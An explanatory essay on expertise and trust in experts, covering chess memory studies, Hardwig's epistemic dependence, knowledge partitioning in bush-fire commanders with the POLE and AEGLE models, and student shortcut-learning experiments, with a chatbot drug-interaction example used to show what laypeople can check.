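# Knowledge, expertise and what people can verify without training in a field

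## What it means to know something, to be expert in it, and to check it

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge, usually starts from one person and one claim. On the standard analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons to believe it. A lucky guess is not knowledge, because the guesser has no good reasons. Everyday beliefs fit this analysis less well, because often it is other people who have the good reasons. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, have never seen the studies and could not judge them if they did.

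The same is true of much of what people act on. Patients take medicines and jurors convict defendants largely on someone else's word, and AI systems now supply a growing share of the answers people rely on. How far anyone can check such answers depends partly on what expertise is, which psychologists have studied in experiments, and partly on when it is reasonable to trust expertise, which is a question for philosophers.

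### Experts and novices

A domain is a field of knowledge or skill, such as radiology, fire prediction or number theory. Expertise is reliably superior performance on the tasks of one domain, gained through training and practice. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) adopts a similar definition from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. An astrologer who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars without making accurate predictions has no expertise in this sense, even if clients believe otherwise. A novice is someone without training in the domain at issue, even if they are an expert in another, such as a heart surgeon dealing with tax law.

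Defining expertise by performance separates it from reputation and confidence. Early studies reviewed by Larrick and Feiler found that practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at making diagnoses. People are also generally poor at calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. When they say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Experience produces expertise only where the task is predictable and feedback is quick and accurate, and some professions offer neither. Performance can also be hard to measure. Mathematicians have no equivalent of the numerical rating that chess players get from their results. *Mathematical expertise*, a study of memory and creativity in the field, reports that researchers typically count anyone who has studied mathematics at university as an expert.

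So much of the early evidence comes from chess partly because players have ratings. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider better moves than weaker players from the start, but do not consider more moves or search further ahead. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur (class A, in the American grading) and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then rebuilt as much as they could from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real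 positions.

Their explanation was that the master sees groups of pieces where the beginner sees individual ones. Anyone's short-term memory holds only a handful of items. But if each item is a familiar cluster of four or five pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, five items cover most of the pieces on a board. Boards with randomly placed pieces contain few such clusters.

One player at each level is weak evidence, and later work qualified the result for random boards. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several domains and found a moderate correlation between skill and memory even for random material. They point out that some small familiar patterns remain by chance after shuffling. So a master still has an advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one.

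The main effect has held up well outside chess. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment with go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and the same black and white stones. Experimenters taught people both games and showed them the same pattern twice, the second time rotated and with the colours swapped. When people thought they were looking at a go position, they remembered the stones that matter in go almost twice as well as the others. When they thought it was a gomoku position, they remembered the stones that matter in gomoku better. In another study, the most experienced computer programmers recalled 18 lines of a working program but only six of a scrambled one.

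The other classic case concerns a student with an ordinary memory. Steve Faloon, known in the literature as SF, was a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate and a serious runner whose test scores were much like those of his fellow students, as Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes how he practiced a single task. He heard random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. If he got the list right, the next one was a digit longer, and if not, a digit shorter. He began at seven digits, which is normal, and reached 38 after about six months and 70 after 18 months and some 200 hours of practice. His best score by the end of the experiment was 82.

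He did it by turning digits into something he already knew about. On the fifth day of practice he began to hear them as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that didn't make a plausible time. This coding cannot fully explain his performance, because seven groups of four digits come to only 28. Faloon also learned to organize the groups in a fixed hierarchy, with a place ready for each before the list began. Another volunteer invented a good code based on dates and times of day but no such hierarchy, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits.

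Three months into the training, Chase and Ericsson switched Faloon from digits to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants. This was a single session with one person, long before his best scores, but it agrees with the chess results. Faloon had become an expert at remembering strings of digits without improving his memory in general. Brilliance in one domain is therefore weak evidence of an expert's competence in another.

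### What experts know and cannot always explain

*Knowledge and Expertise* (Lewandowsky, Little and Kalish, 2008) treats these subjects together. It is a 27-page chapter in the second edition of the *Handbook of Applied Cognition*, a reference work on the uses of cognitive psychology edited by Durso, Nickerson and colleagues (2007). The editors placed it among the fundamentals, between working memory and memory for events. The chapter's listed topics include mnemonists (people who memorise arbitrary material by technique), medical diagnosis, computer simulation and the limits of human information processing.

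In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict the spread of bush fires and found them usually accurate, but with some large errors. Knowledge partitioning means holding separate parcels of knowledge about one problem, which are used in different contexts and may contradict each other. A good average can therefore hide systematic failures, and a novice who relies on that average can't tell when to expect one.

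Many psychologists think experts organise what they know in schemas, structures that link facts by cause and purpose. Larrick and Feiler give examples from firefighting and physics. Experienced firefighters think about what produced a fire and what it will do next, while novices notice its colour and heat. Physicists sort problems by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of momentum, while beginners sort them by surface features, such as a sloping plane. Schemas let experts pick out the few cues that matter and act on them quickly.

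They also make an expert's judgment hard to inspect. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from the list followed by the photograph. Hospital residents, the least experienced group, did better when they read the list first, while family doctors and dermatologists did worse. A patient might ask to see such a list, but it hindered the doctors who were best at the task. With long practice, steps that once took conscious effort become automatic, and experts who try to describe their methods often give incomplete or even wrong accounts. It is still sensible to ask an expert "How do you know?", but the answer may be a reconstruction rather than a record of how the expert reached the judgment.

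People can seldom become expert enough in a field to judge its claims for themselves. Estimates of the practice needed vary from about 3,000 hours, for some chess grandmasters, to a much-quoted 10,000. Nobody has time to do that in more than a few of the hundreds of fields they have beliefs about.

### Believing on someone else's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig starts from this shortage of time in an argument about rationality. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he asks whether a person's belief is irrational if they hold it only because an expert does. The person has not done the research and could not do it, and may be unable to judge the expert's evidence or even understand it.

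Hardwig thinks not, provided that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are unusual because they are not evidence for p. If A has run a careful trial of a drug, B's hearing about A does not change how strong the case for the drug is. B has evidence only that A carried out the inquiry the question requires. A chain of such appeals (B trusts C, who trusts A) is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence itself. Epistemic dependence is holding a belief on the strength of reasons that someone else has and you do not.

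Hardwig's main argument for calling such beliefs rational is that the alternative is absurd. If they were irrational, nearly everything that people in a complex society believe would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could examine a smaller share of what is known. He adds that people who tried to think for themselves about everything, the ideal he finds in Kant and behind Descartes's method of doubt, would in practice end up with crude and untested opinions.

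Scientists also rely on evidence they have not seen themselves. Hardwig's best example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. It reports how often a beam of light produces a certain kind of short-lived particle. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows the result, so its members may say "we know" but not "I know". He leaves the choice to the reader. Psychologists have since developed an idea similar to the second, called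 the community of knowledge, in which each person holds a small part of what a group knows, along with pointers to the rest.

An obvious objection is that this is still blind trust, and Hardwig himself provides much of the support for it. He says a layman who asks good questions will catch a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". A patient who suspects that his doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. Asking other doctors helps, but the patient is then relying on them too. When the best experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or choose on grounds that are not rational. Even a careful person may fall for a false claim to expertise.

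Hardwig has to reply that trust is blind only when a layman has no reasons at all concerning the expert, and that laymen usually have some. This seems right, but it makes his argument more modest than it first looks. Hardwig shows that dependence can be rational and that nobody can avoid it. He does not show that any particular act of trust is a good one, because that depends on how good the layman's reasons are, and he says rather little about how laymen get them. He does allow that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who stands to gain from the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He observes that such charges matter more coming from a layman than from a fellow expert, who can ignore the motive and test the argument.

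### Direct and indirect checks

The layman and the fellow expert differ in how they check a claim. A direct check tests the claim itself, by following the reasoning, repeating the calculation or looking at the evidence. An indirect check tests the source of the claim, for example by its track record, its motives or its agreement with other sources. The legal scholar Dan Kahan holds that everybody relies mostly on indirect checks. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, he writes that people, including scientists, must use far more science than anyone could understand or verify, and that they don't manage this by becoming expert in each science.

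A direct check does not always require expertise. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can see who won. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are. An expert who can repeat 80 digits can demonstrate it to anybody with a copy of the list. A forensic examiner who declares that two marks match gives jurors very little they can check directly, so they have to rely on indirect checks, some of which work much better than others.

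Hardwig's formula is hard to apply to AI systems because it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to have good reasons. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, extends epistemic dependence to such systems and holds that a system need not understand the truth if it tracks the truth reliably. Whether to rely on a system then depends mainly on its demonstrated competence and on whether others can test what it produces. The domain in which it showed that competence also matters. The findings on chess players and on Faloon concern humans, so they do not settle whether a chatbot that is good at arithmetic is also good at pharmacology.

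Suppose a woman of seventy takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and has a sore knee. She asks a chatbot whether she can take paracetamol. The chatbot replies that two 500 mg tablets four times a day make 4,000 mg, the usual maximum for an adult. It adds that regular paracetamol use can strengthen the effect of warfarin, and gives the title of a study. It concludes that the interaction is too small to matter in her case.

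She can check the multiplication directly by doing it herself. To confirm the maximum, she can read the leaflet in the packet, but then she relies on the manufacturer and the regulator. She can find out in a minute or two whether the study exists by searching for its title. She can probably tell from the summary whether it is about these two drugs, but it is harder for her to judge whether it was a good study.

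She cannot check the conclusion about her own case, because it depends on how long she means to take the tablets, her weight, her liver, her other medicines, how steady her clotting tests have been, and how much each of these counts. She may not know that these things are relevant, in which case she will not notice that the chatbot never asked about them.

The parts of the answer she can check give her some evidence about the parts she can't. If the study doesn't exist, she has a strong reason to distrust the rest of the answer, but finding that it does exist is a much weaker reason to trust it, because citing a real study takes no clinical judgment. Correct arithmetic is even weaker evidence. After three successful checks on the easy parts, she may feel that she has checked the whole answer, even though she hasn't checked the part that could hurt her.

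For that part she needs another source. A second chatbot that learned from much the same texts may repeat the same mistake, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A pharmacist who can see her clotting results can check the claim against them. That still leaves her in B's position, but with better reason to believe that somebody has looked at the evidence about her.

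## Fire commanders who gave opposite answers about the same fire

The direction of a bush fire depends mainly on the wind and the slope of the ground. Other things being equal, fire runs with the wind and uphill. If the wind blows up a slope, both push the fire the same way. If a moderate or strong wind blows down the slope, the fire still goes with the wind, but more slowly. The direction is harder to predict when a light wind blows downhill, because the wind pushes the fire down while the slope draws it up, and the fire follows whichever effect is stronger.

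Lewandowsky and Kirsner asked expert fire commanders to make predictions about such cases. The physics is complicated but well understood, so each prediction could be compared with a correct answer. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, add that these commanders had more than 15 years' experience and that their training had strongly emphasized the physics of fire. In the first of two experiments, the commanders made their large errors when wind and slope opposed each other.

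In the second experiment, Lewandowsky and Kirsner also varied whether the fire was presented as one that crews had to bring under control or as a back burn, which firefighters light in the path of a larger fire to starve it of fuel. The commanders uniformly expected the fire to run with the wind when it had to be controlled, but they expected an identical fire to run uphill, into the wind, when it was a back burn.

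A back burn follows the same physics as any other fire, so one of these predictions was wrong, probably the first. *Expertise in the management of bushfires* (Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues, 1997) mentions earlier research in which expert firefighters sometimes gave too little weight to terrain. A commander who neglects the slope will expect the fire to go with the wind. This mistake is dangerous because a crew standing uphill would be in the fire's path.

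The label did not affect novices who made the same predictions. This suggests that the commanders' contradiction came from something they had learned on the job, not from a general human tendency to be swayed by wording. The novices did not necessarily predict better, since consistent predictions can still be wrong.

### Why the label is usually a good guide

Lewandowsky and colleagues explain what the commanders could have learned. Most fires that crews have to control are driven overall by wind, because a large fire crosses slopes that face in many directions. Firefighters tend not to light back burns in strong wind, however, and they choose starting points from which the back burn is likely to advance towards the main fire. The main fire moves with the wind, so the back burn has to travel against the wind, and an uphill slope helps it do so.

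The label therefore predicts the direction quite well without affecting it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 95 of every 100 fires needing control run with the wind, and that 90 of every 100 back burns run uphill. A commander who ignored wind and slope and used only the label would be right for 185 of the 200 fires. The other 15 would be unusual for their kind, such as a fire needing control on a steep slope in a light breeze.

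Lewandowsky and colleagues think the commanders were using an expedient rule, a simple rule that is right most of the time and that people use in place of a more complex rule that is always right. The complex rule here, which combines wind and slope, is not too hard to learn, because novices can learn it if they first see a diagram of how the two interact. The researchers suspect that the commanders learned the expedient rule first and that it then interfered with learning the complex one, and they tested this idea on students.

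The commanders in the experiment knew the wind and the slope, so the label "back burn" gave them no more information about where the fire would go. The label can be evidence when a wind reading is in doubt, since a commander could reasonably take it as a sign that the wind was light.

### One shortcut or two parcels of knowledge

The commanders may have used a single shortcut, predicting a fire's direction from its label alone. Or they may have known how both wind-driven and slope-driven fires behave, but kept the two kinds of knowledge separate and used the label to choose between them. Only the second explanation is knowledge partitioning, and it implies that a commander who gets the uncontrolled fire wrong has the right knowledge but doesn't use it.

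Both interpretations are consistent with the commanders' predictions, so those predictions cannot show which one is correct. Researchers therefore taught people new tasks in the laboratory, where they could control what each person learned and under which label.

In 2002 Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang ran a set of experiments on function learning, which means learning how one quantity depends on another. They taught people with no firefighting expertise a U-shaped relationship, modelled on how fast a fire spreads across a slope as a downhill wind gets stronger. On the left of the U, the wind is light and the fire climbs the slope, so more wind slows it down. At the bottom, the effects of wind and slope balance. On the right, the fire runs with the wind, so more wind speeds it up. Most of the examples on the left had the label "back burn", and most of those on the right "to be controlled".

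The experimenters tested wind speeds from both sides of the U under both labels. Under each label, people answered much like comparison groups who had learned only the half of the U mostly paired with that label. People who had practised on strong winds mostly under the other label responded to a strong wind labelled "back burn" almost as if they had never seen one. This is hard to explain as a shortcut from label to answer, because the label indicated only which part of the relationship to use.

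Lee-Xieng Yang and Lewandowsky found the same thing in categorization, or learning to sort items into groups. *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* (2003) reported four experiments, and *Knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2004) reported two more that used shapes. Each shape was a rectangle with a vertical bar inside it, and its category depended on how the rectangle's height compared with the bar's position. Shapes in a middle band belonged to category A, and shapes on either side belonged to category B.

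During training, shapes near the lower edge of the band had one colour and shapes near the upper edge had another. Half the shapes of each colour were As and half were Bs, so people couldn't guess the category from colour alone. Colour showed only which edge of the band mattered. In the test, many people applied the edge that went with the colour and ignored the other edge, even for shapes far beyond the ignored edge, so they put the same shape in category A when it had one colour and in category B when it had the other.

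It is as if a trainee nurse learned on night shifts which body temperatures are too low, learned on day shifts which are too high, and then called 41°C normal because it was night.

About a third of the learners in these experiments partitioned their knowledge completely, and a slightly larger group did not partition it at all. Other tasks give similar results. In Yang and Lee's *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, people predicted the position of a moving target, and some came to rely on a context cue.

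The colour experiments are the best evidence that people can hold separate parcels of knowledge, because colour by itself did not favour either answer. They do not prove that the fire commanders did so, because the label did predict the fire's direction for them, and they may simply have relied on it.

### A model with several rules and a gate

Kalish, Lewandowsky and the psychologist John Kruschke turned the idea into a computer model called POLE, which they published in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). Each "expert" in the model is a simple rule that uses a straight line to predict one quantity from another, such as the speed of a fire from the wind speed. A second part of the model, the gate, selects which rule to use.

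*Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) describes how such models work. The gate compares a new case with cases in memory and gives more weight to the lines that fit similar cases. After the correct answer arrives, the gate shifts weight towards the lines that predicted it well and away from those that did not. The model can then learn a curve such as the U as a falling line in one region and a rising line in another.

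*Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts* (Harris and Minda, 2005) introduces AEGLE, a simpler relative of POLE whose equations make the steps easier to follow. The main difference is that POLE, as the paper describes it, has many fixed lines, while AEGLE has a few lines and adjusts them as it learns. The example below uses AEGLE's equations with invented numbers.

**The lines.** Each line *k* makes a prediction *O* from the wind speed *x*:

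*Oₖ* = *wₖx* − *bₖ*

Here *w* is the steepness of the line and *b* sets its height. Wind speed, *x*, runs from 0 to 1. A falling line predicts a fire speed of 0.9 − 0.8*x*, and a rising line predicts 0.1 + 0.8*x*. At a wind speed of 0.3, they predict 0.66 and 0.34.

**The gate.** Suppose the learner remembers two cases, a back burn in a wind of 0.2 and a fire to be controlled in a wind of 0.8. The similarity *a* between the new case and remembered case *j* is

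*aⱼ* = exp(−*c* × *dⱼ*)

where *d* is the total difference between the two cases. A different label adds 1 to the difference in wind. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by *c* (2 in this example). Each line then gets a level of support *G*, the sum of these similarities weighted by learned links *g*:

*Gₖ* = Σⱼ *gₖⱼaⱼ*

Let the remembered back burn have a link of 1 to the falling line, the remembered fire to be controlled a link of 1 to the rising line, and the other two links be 0. The probability that line *k* gives the answer is

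*Pₖ* = exp(*φGₖ*) / Σ exp(*φG*)

where the sum covers all the lines and *φ* (5 in this example) sets how strongly the gate favours the line with the most support. For the same wind of 0.3, the two labels give these results:

| | "Back burn" | "To be controlled" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the remembered back burn | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to the remembered fire to be controlled | 0.05 | 0.37 |
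| Chance that the falling line answers | 98% | 22% |
| Chance that the rising line answers | 2% | 78% |
| Most likely prediction of fire speed | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The wind is the same in both columns, but the most likely prediction under one label is nearly twice the prediction under the other.

**Feedback.** Suppose the label was "to be controlled", the learner predicted 0.34, and the true speed turns out to be 0.60. The falling line was off by 0.06 and the rising line by 0.26. The gate now gets a target *t* for each line, which is the smallest error divided by that line's own error, squared. This gives 1 for the falling line and about 0.05 for the rising line. Every link then moves a little towards its target:

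change in *gₖⱼ* = rate × (*tₖ* − *Gₖ*) × *aⱼ*

With a learning rate of 0.5, the chance that the rising line answers this same question drops from 78% to 70%.

The lines themselves also change. If *y* is the true speed, the steepness of each line moves by

change in *wₖ* = rate × (*y* − *Oₖ*) × *Pₖ* × *x*

and its height moves by a similar amount, with the average wind speed (0.5 here) in place of *x*. (The full model also carries over part of the previous change, which is zero on a first trial.) At the same rate, the rising line's prediction for this case moves from 0.34 to 0.40, while the falling line's stays at about 0.66.

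The rising line moves more partly because its error was larger, and partly because the formula adjusts each line in proportion to *P*, its responsibility for the case. The rising line has only 2% of the responsibility under the label "back burn", so experience with back burns hardly changes it. If commanders learn in anything like this way, many more years of back burns would do little to correct what they expect of other fires.

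The gate chooses between lines rather than averaging them, so someone who answers the "to be controlled" question many times should give some answers near 0.34, some near 0.66 and few near the average of 0.41. POLE also predicts, rather surprisingly, that repeated answers to one question will form separate clusters, and its creators report three experiments that support this. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, in which the training examples lay on two parallel line segments with a gap between them. For values inside the gap, many people gave some answers that fitted one line and some that fitted the other.

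People also switch in this way when they judge colours rather than lines. In *A Mixture of Experts in Associative Generalization*, Lee, Lovibond and colleagues studied what people expect after learning that an aqua rectangle leads to an electric shock and a slightly greener one does not. Some people expect a shock from colours close to the aqua one, and others expect it more the bluer the colour gets. A model in which each person holds both rules and switches between them described the answers better than one that averaged the rules.

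### Rivals and limits

Older theories of function learning do not easily explain these results. In some, people fit one overall formula to what they have seen, and in others they answer by similarity to remembered examples. Lucas and colleagues point out that both kinds of theory give a single most likely answer to each question, so neither produces two clusters. Yang and Lewandowsky found a similar problem in categorization, where a model that relied only on remembered examples could not reproduce their results but a mixture of rules and examples could.

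POLE has had a mixed reception. Harris tried to rebuild it with help from Kalish, who supplied part of the original program, but could not reproduce the published behaviour without radically changing the reported settings. This is a serious problem for POLE as a precise theory but less of one for partitioning, because one of Harris and Minda's own models also partitions. They trained it on two curves, one rising and one falling, with a cue to show which applied. By the last round of training, it chose the wrong line only once.

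Proulx, Hélie and colleagues (2007), in *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, tested the psychology more directly by varying the firefighting task. Fewer people partitioned their knowledge when the display contained extra irrelevant information, and some of those who did partition it used curves instead of straight lines. With more training, partitioning into straight lines seemed to disappear, and the partitioning that remained reflected people's difficulty judging where the bottom of the U was. Proulx and colleagues concluded that people use several rules and a way of choosing between them, but that the rules are not always straight lines and partitioning is less widespread than POLE implies.

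Partitioning also depends on how hard the task is. Later experiments in Lewandowsky's laboratory used the same two-edged categories with four kinds of shape, and people partitioned their knowledge with three of them. They did not do so with plain rectangles that differed in height and width, which they learned much faster than the other shapes. Tilting the rectangles by ten degrees made little difference, but partitioning appeared when the experimenters also rearranged the categories in a way that made the task much harder at first. Across all these experiments, 14 of 100 learners partitioned their knowledge completely and 17 did so in part. Another 58 used both edges correctly whatever the colour, and the researchers could identify no rule that the other 11 followed.

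Partitioning is therefore common but far from universal, and both an easy task and further practice seem to reduce it. This makes the commanders' answers puzzling, since they had far more practice than anyone in a laboratory. Feedback may explain the difference. A laboratory learner sees the correct answer after every trial, whereas a commander who relies on the label is usually right and may rarely see it clearly fail. This explanation would fit the general finding that experience produces expertise only where feedback is quick and accurate, but none of these experiments tested it on commanders.

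Lucas and colleagues instead ask what an ideal learner would do. Two quantities are often related in more than one way, depending on something the learner can't see. In some hybrid cars, for example, the same pressure on the accelerator has different effects depending on whether the combustion engine is running. An ideal learner should therefore allow that the examples may come from several relationships, but prefer to assume only a few.

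Their model does this with Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Before using the details of a new case, it gives each known relationship a probability proportional to the number of earlier cases that followed it. A fixed number, *α*, sets the probability of a new relationship. If six earlier cases followed one relationship, three followed another and *α* is 1, the probabilities for the next case are 6/10 for the first, 3/10 for the second and 1/10 for a new one.

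Lucas and colleagues compared their models with the answers of a small sample, 12 people from the three POLE experiments. The models that allowed several relationships reproduced the double answers, but one that allowed only a single relationship did not. These models describe what a good learner should conclude, not the steps by which people get there, so they don't compete directly with POLE.

It does suggest that partitioning, or using separate rules for separate situations, is often reasonable. It is the right response when the situations differ in some hidden way. Partitioning fails for the commanders because nothing relevant was hidden. They knew the wind and the slope, and the same physics applied under both labels.

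### Asking the same question under two descriptions

Someone who relied on one of these commanders would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The commander would have given the same answer each time to a question about an uncontrolled fire, and his record would have looked good because his predictions were usually right. Asking a colleague would not have helped, because the commanders all gave the same answer. They may have learned the same mistake from the same kind of experience.

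A novice can learn more by describing the same problem to the expert in a second way. This tests the commander, not the forecast, so the novice doesn't need to be able to predict fires. If the commander says that a fire will run downhill when it is described as one to be controlled, but uphill when it is described as a back burn, with the same wind and slope, at least one answer is wrong. The novice still doesn't know which, but has a good reason not to act on either until the commander has explained the difference.

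The test works best if the expert doesn't notice it. An expert who hears both versions together may make the answers match, so it is better to present them at different times or to two people with similar training. Both versions should also describe situations the expert meets in real work. The commanders' contradiction appeared between two ordinary kinds of fire, and an artificial rewording might not have brought out either habit.

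The main difficulty is knowing that the two descriptions are of the same problem. In the fire case, this takes some knowledge of physics, because a novice could easily suppose that back burns behave differently. Sometimes a change of description does matter. A doctor can be unconcerned by a resting pulse of 45 in a competitive cyclist but investigate the same pulse in an inactive patient who keeps fainting, without being inconsistent. A novice can more safely rely on changes that cannot affect the answer, such as giving a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or saying that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation instead of that 10 die.

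Matching answers are only weak evidence that an expert's knowledge is consistent, because two other descriptions that nobody tried might have produced contradictory answers. They are even weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a commander who always ignored the slope would give matching answers even when the slope made them wrong.

For this reason, it also helps to ask about the expert's record on hard cases. The commanders would have given a reassuring answer if asked how often they were right. A novice could ask how often they were right when a light wind was blowing downhill, which is when they made their large errors, but would have to know enough about fire to ask that.

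The woman who asked a chatbot about paracetamol and warfarin could run the same test by asking again about acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol, and Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. She should start a new conversation for each version, keep the dose and her medical details the same, and say which country she is in, because official dose limits can differ. She should also ask each version several times, because chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. If the advice changes with the names and not just from one attempt to the next, the chatbot's answer depends on wording that makes no difference to how the drugs affect her. She would still need the pharmacist to tell her which answer was right.

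## Students who kept a shortcut after being shown the better rule

Lewandowsky and colleagues could no longer find out whether the fire commanders had learned to go by the label before they learned the better rule, which combines wind and slope. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, they therefore taught students a version of the task and controlled when each group found out about the better rule.

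### A shortcut that was right for 75% of fires

Sixty undergraduates took part in the first experiment. On each trial a computer gave them a wind speed, a slope and a label, either firefighting or back burning. The wind always blew downhill. The student predicted whether the fire would run down with the wind or up the slope, and then saw the correct answer.

Training used the same 16 fires over and over. The label alone gave the right answer for 12 of them, because most of the back burns ran uphill and most of the other fires ran with the wind. The remaining four were exceptions. A student who combined wind and slope in the right way could get all 16 right without memorising any. The researchers set the correct answers with an equation for the angle between the flames and the ground, which they chose to be plausible rather than physically exact:

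angle = 94.75 − slope + 0.21 × wind + 0.01 × wind²

The fire runs uphill if the angle is below 90 degrees and with the wind if it is above 90. For a firefighting case with a wind of 18 kilometres per hour and a slope of 12 degrees, the angle is 94.75 − 12 + 3.78 + 3.24 = 89.77. This fire therefore runs uphill, although its label suggests that it runs with the wind.

The students never had to do this sum. Some of them saw a simple diagram instead, in which wind tilts the flames towards the ground on one side and a rising slope brings the ground closer to them on the other. The fire spreads in the direction the flames point, which depends on whether the wind or the slope has the stronger effect. Twenty students had this diagram from the start, another 20 saw it halfway through, and the last 20 never saw it.

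Every group trained for two phases of 152 trials, with a test after each phase. The computer left out the four exceptions for the first 24 trials of each phase, so the shortcut always worked in those trials.

### High scores without the better rule

The tests gave no feedback and included eight new fires, two of which were exceptions to the shortcut. With 20 students in each group, that makes 40 answers per group on the new exceptions. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

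| | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram from the start | 18 of 40 (45%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Diagram from halfway | 6 of 40 (15%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| No diagram | 7 of 40 (18%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

The diagram helped students who had it from the start. Students who were shown it halfway through gave five more correct answers than before, but those who never saw it gave four more, so showing it late made no detectable difference.

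The 45% score is an average over students who answered in quite different ways, so it doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing, although guessing between two possible answers would give a similar score. When Lewandowsky and colleagues sorted the students by their pattern of answers, more of the diagram-first group fitted the correct rule after phase one, and fewer fitted the shortcut. Across all groups and both tests, 80 of the 120 sets of answers fitted the shortcut, 28 fitted the correct rule and 12 fitted neither.

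The training scores didn't show that students had kept the shortcut. By the second test, those who had seen the diagram halfway through were right on about 90% of the 16 fires they had practised, including 80% of the exceptions. They could do this by following the label and memorising the four exceptions. A teacher who looked only at the practice fires would have thought the explanation had worked.

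Even the diagram-first group seemed to rely more on the shortcut in phase two. The gap between its scores on new regular fires and new exceptions widened from 39 to about 55 percentage points, and the group no longer differed reliably from the others. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest this happened because these students had never reached 100% with the harder rule and then began phase two with 24 fires on which the label was always right. Memorising the exceptions would have made the shortcut even more attractive.

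The evidence for this drift is rather weak. The group got only three fewer exceptions right than before. More than half of the widening came from better answers on regular fires, and students who were mastering the correct rule would also have given those answers.

### Which rule the students used

Two new exceptions are too few to show exactly what a student was doing. A student who predicted "uphill" for every slope above nine degrees would have got both right without combining anything. A student could also have got both wrong without looking at the label, by subtracting the slope from the wind speed and predicting "with the wind" if the result was more than two.

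The third experiment was better at telling such rules apart. Sixty students trained for one phase, half of them with the diagram, and then judged 20 combinations of wind and slope under both labels. This is the same check that a novice could make on a commander, by asking one question under two descriptions. On average, students without the diagram changed their answer with the label for 8.0 of the 20 combinations, and students with the diagram did so for 5.2. The researchers then matched each student to the closest of four rules:

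| Closest rule | No diagram | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct combination of wind and slope | 7 | 17 |
| Wind minus slope greater than two | 12 | 7 |
| Label only | 10 | 4 |
| Label, except on the steepest and gentlest slopes | 1 | 2 |

Many students without the diagram did pay attention to wind and slope, but they combined them in the easiest way, by subtracting one from the other. Subtraction was another shortcut, and it gave the right answer for 14 of the 16 training fires.

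The diagram made students more accurate on the fires they practised, but not on new ones. Students with and without the diagram were right on about 65% of the new fires, many of which were close to the boundary between running uphill and running downhill. Those with the diagram did better on exceptions (67% against 52%) and worse on regular fires (64% against 79%). They had mostly stopped relying on the label but could not yet apply the correct rule precisely.

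### A display that did the work

In the second experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues tried a stronger aid with another 60 people. For each training fire, a display drew the angle between the flames and the ground and printed its size in degrees. Anyone who checked whether the angle was above or below 90 degrees could get every fire right, and people who had the display scored about 95%.

People took the tests without the display. Those who had trained without it in phase one and with it in phase two got 23% of new exceptions right before they used it and 30% afterwards. They did worse on the exceptions they had practised (69%) than people who never had the display (84%), probably because they had not needed to memorise them.

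Those who started with the display had learned very little about fires. On the first test they got only 66% of the practised regular fires and 53% of the practised exceptions right. When they later trained without the display, they picked up the shortcut like everyone else.

### Why the shortcut lasted

Lewandowsky and colleagues explain the students' resistance by blocking, in which learning one cue prevents a person or animal from learning about another that arrives later. Suppose a light always comes before food, and then a tone starts to come with the light. The tone on its own will later produce little response, because the light already predicted the food. On the theory they draw on, by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, learning depends on surprise. In a simple version, each cue changes by

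change in strength = rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

Suppose the food counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the light already has a strength of 0.9. When the tone is first added, the surprise is only 0.1, so each cue gains 0.05. The total is now 1 and learning stops. If both cues had been new, the tone would have gained 0.5.

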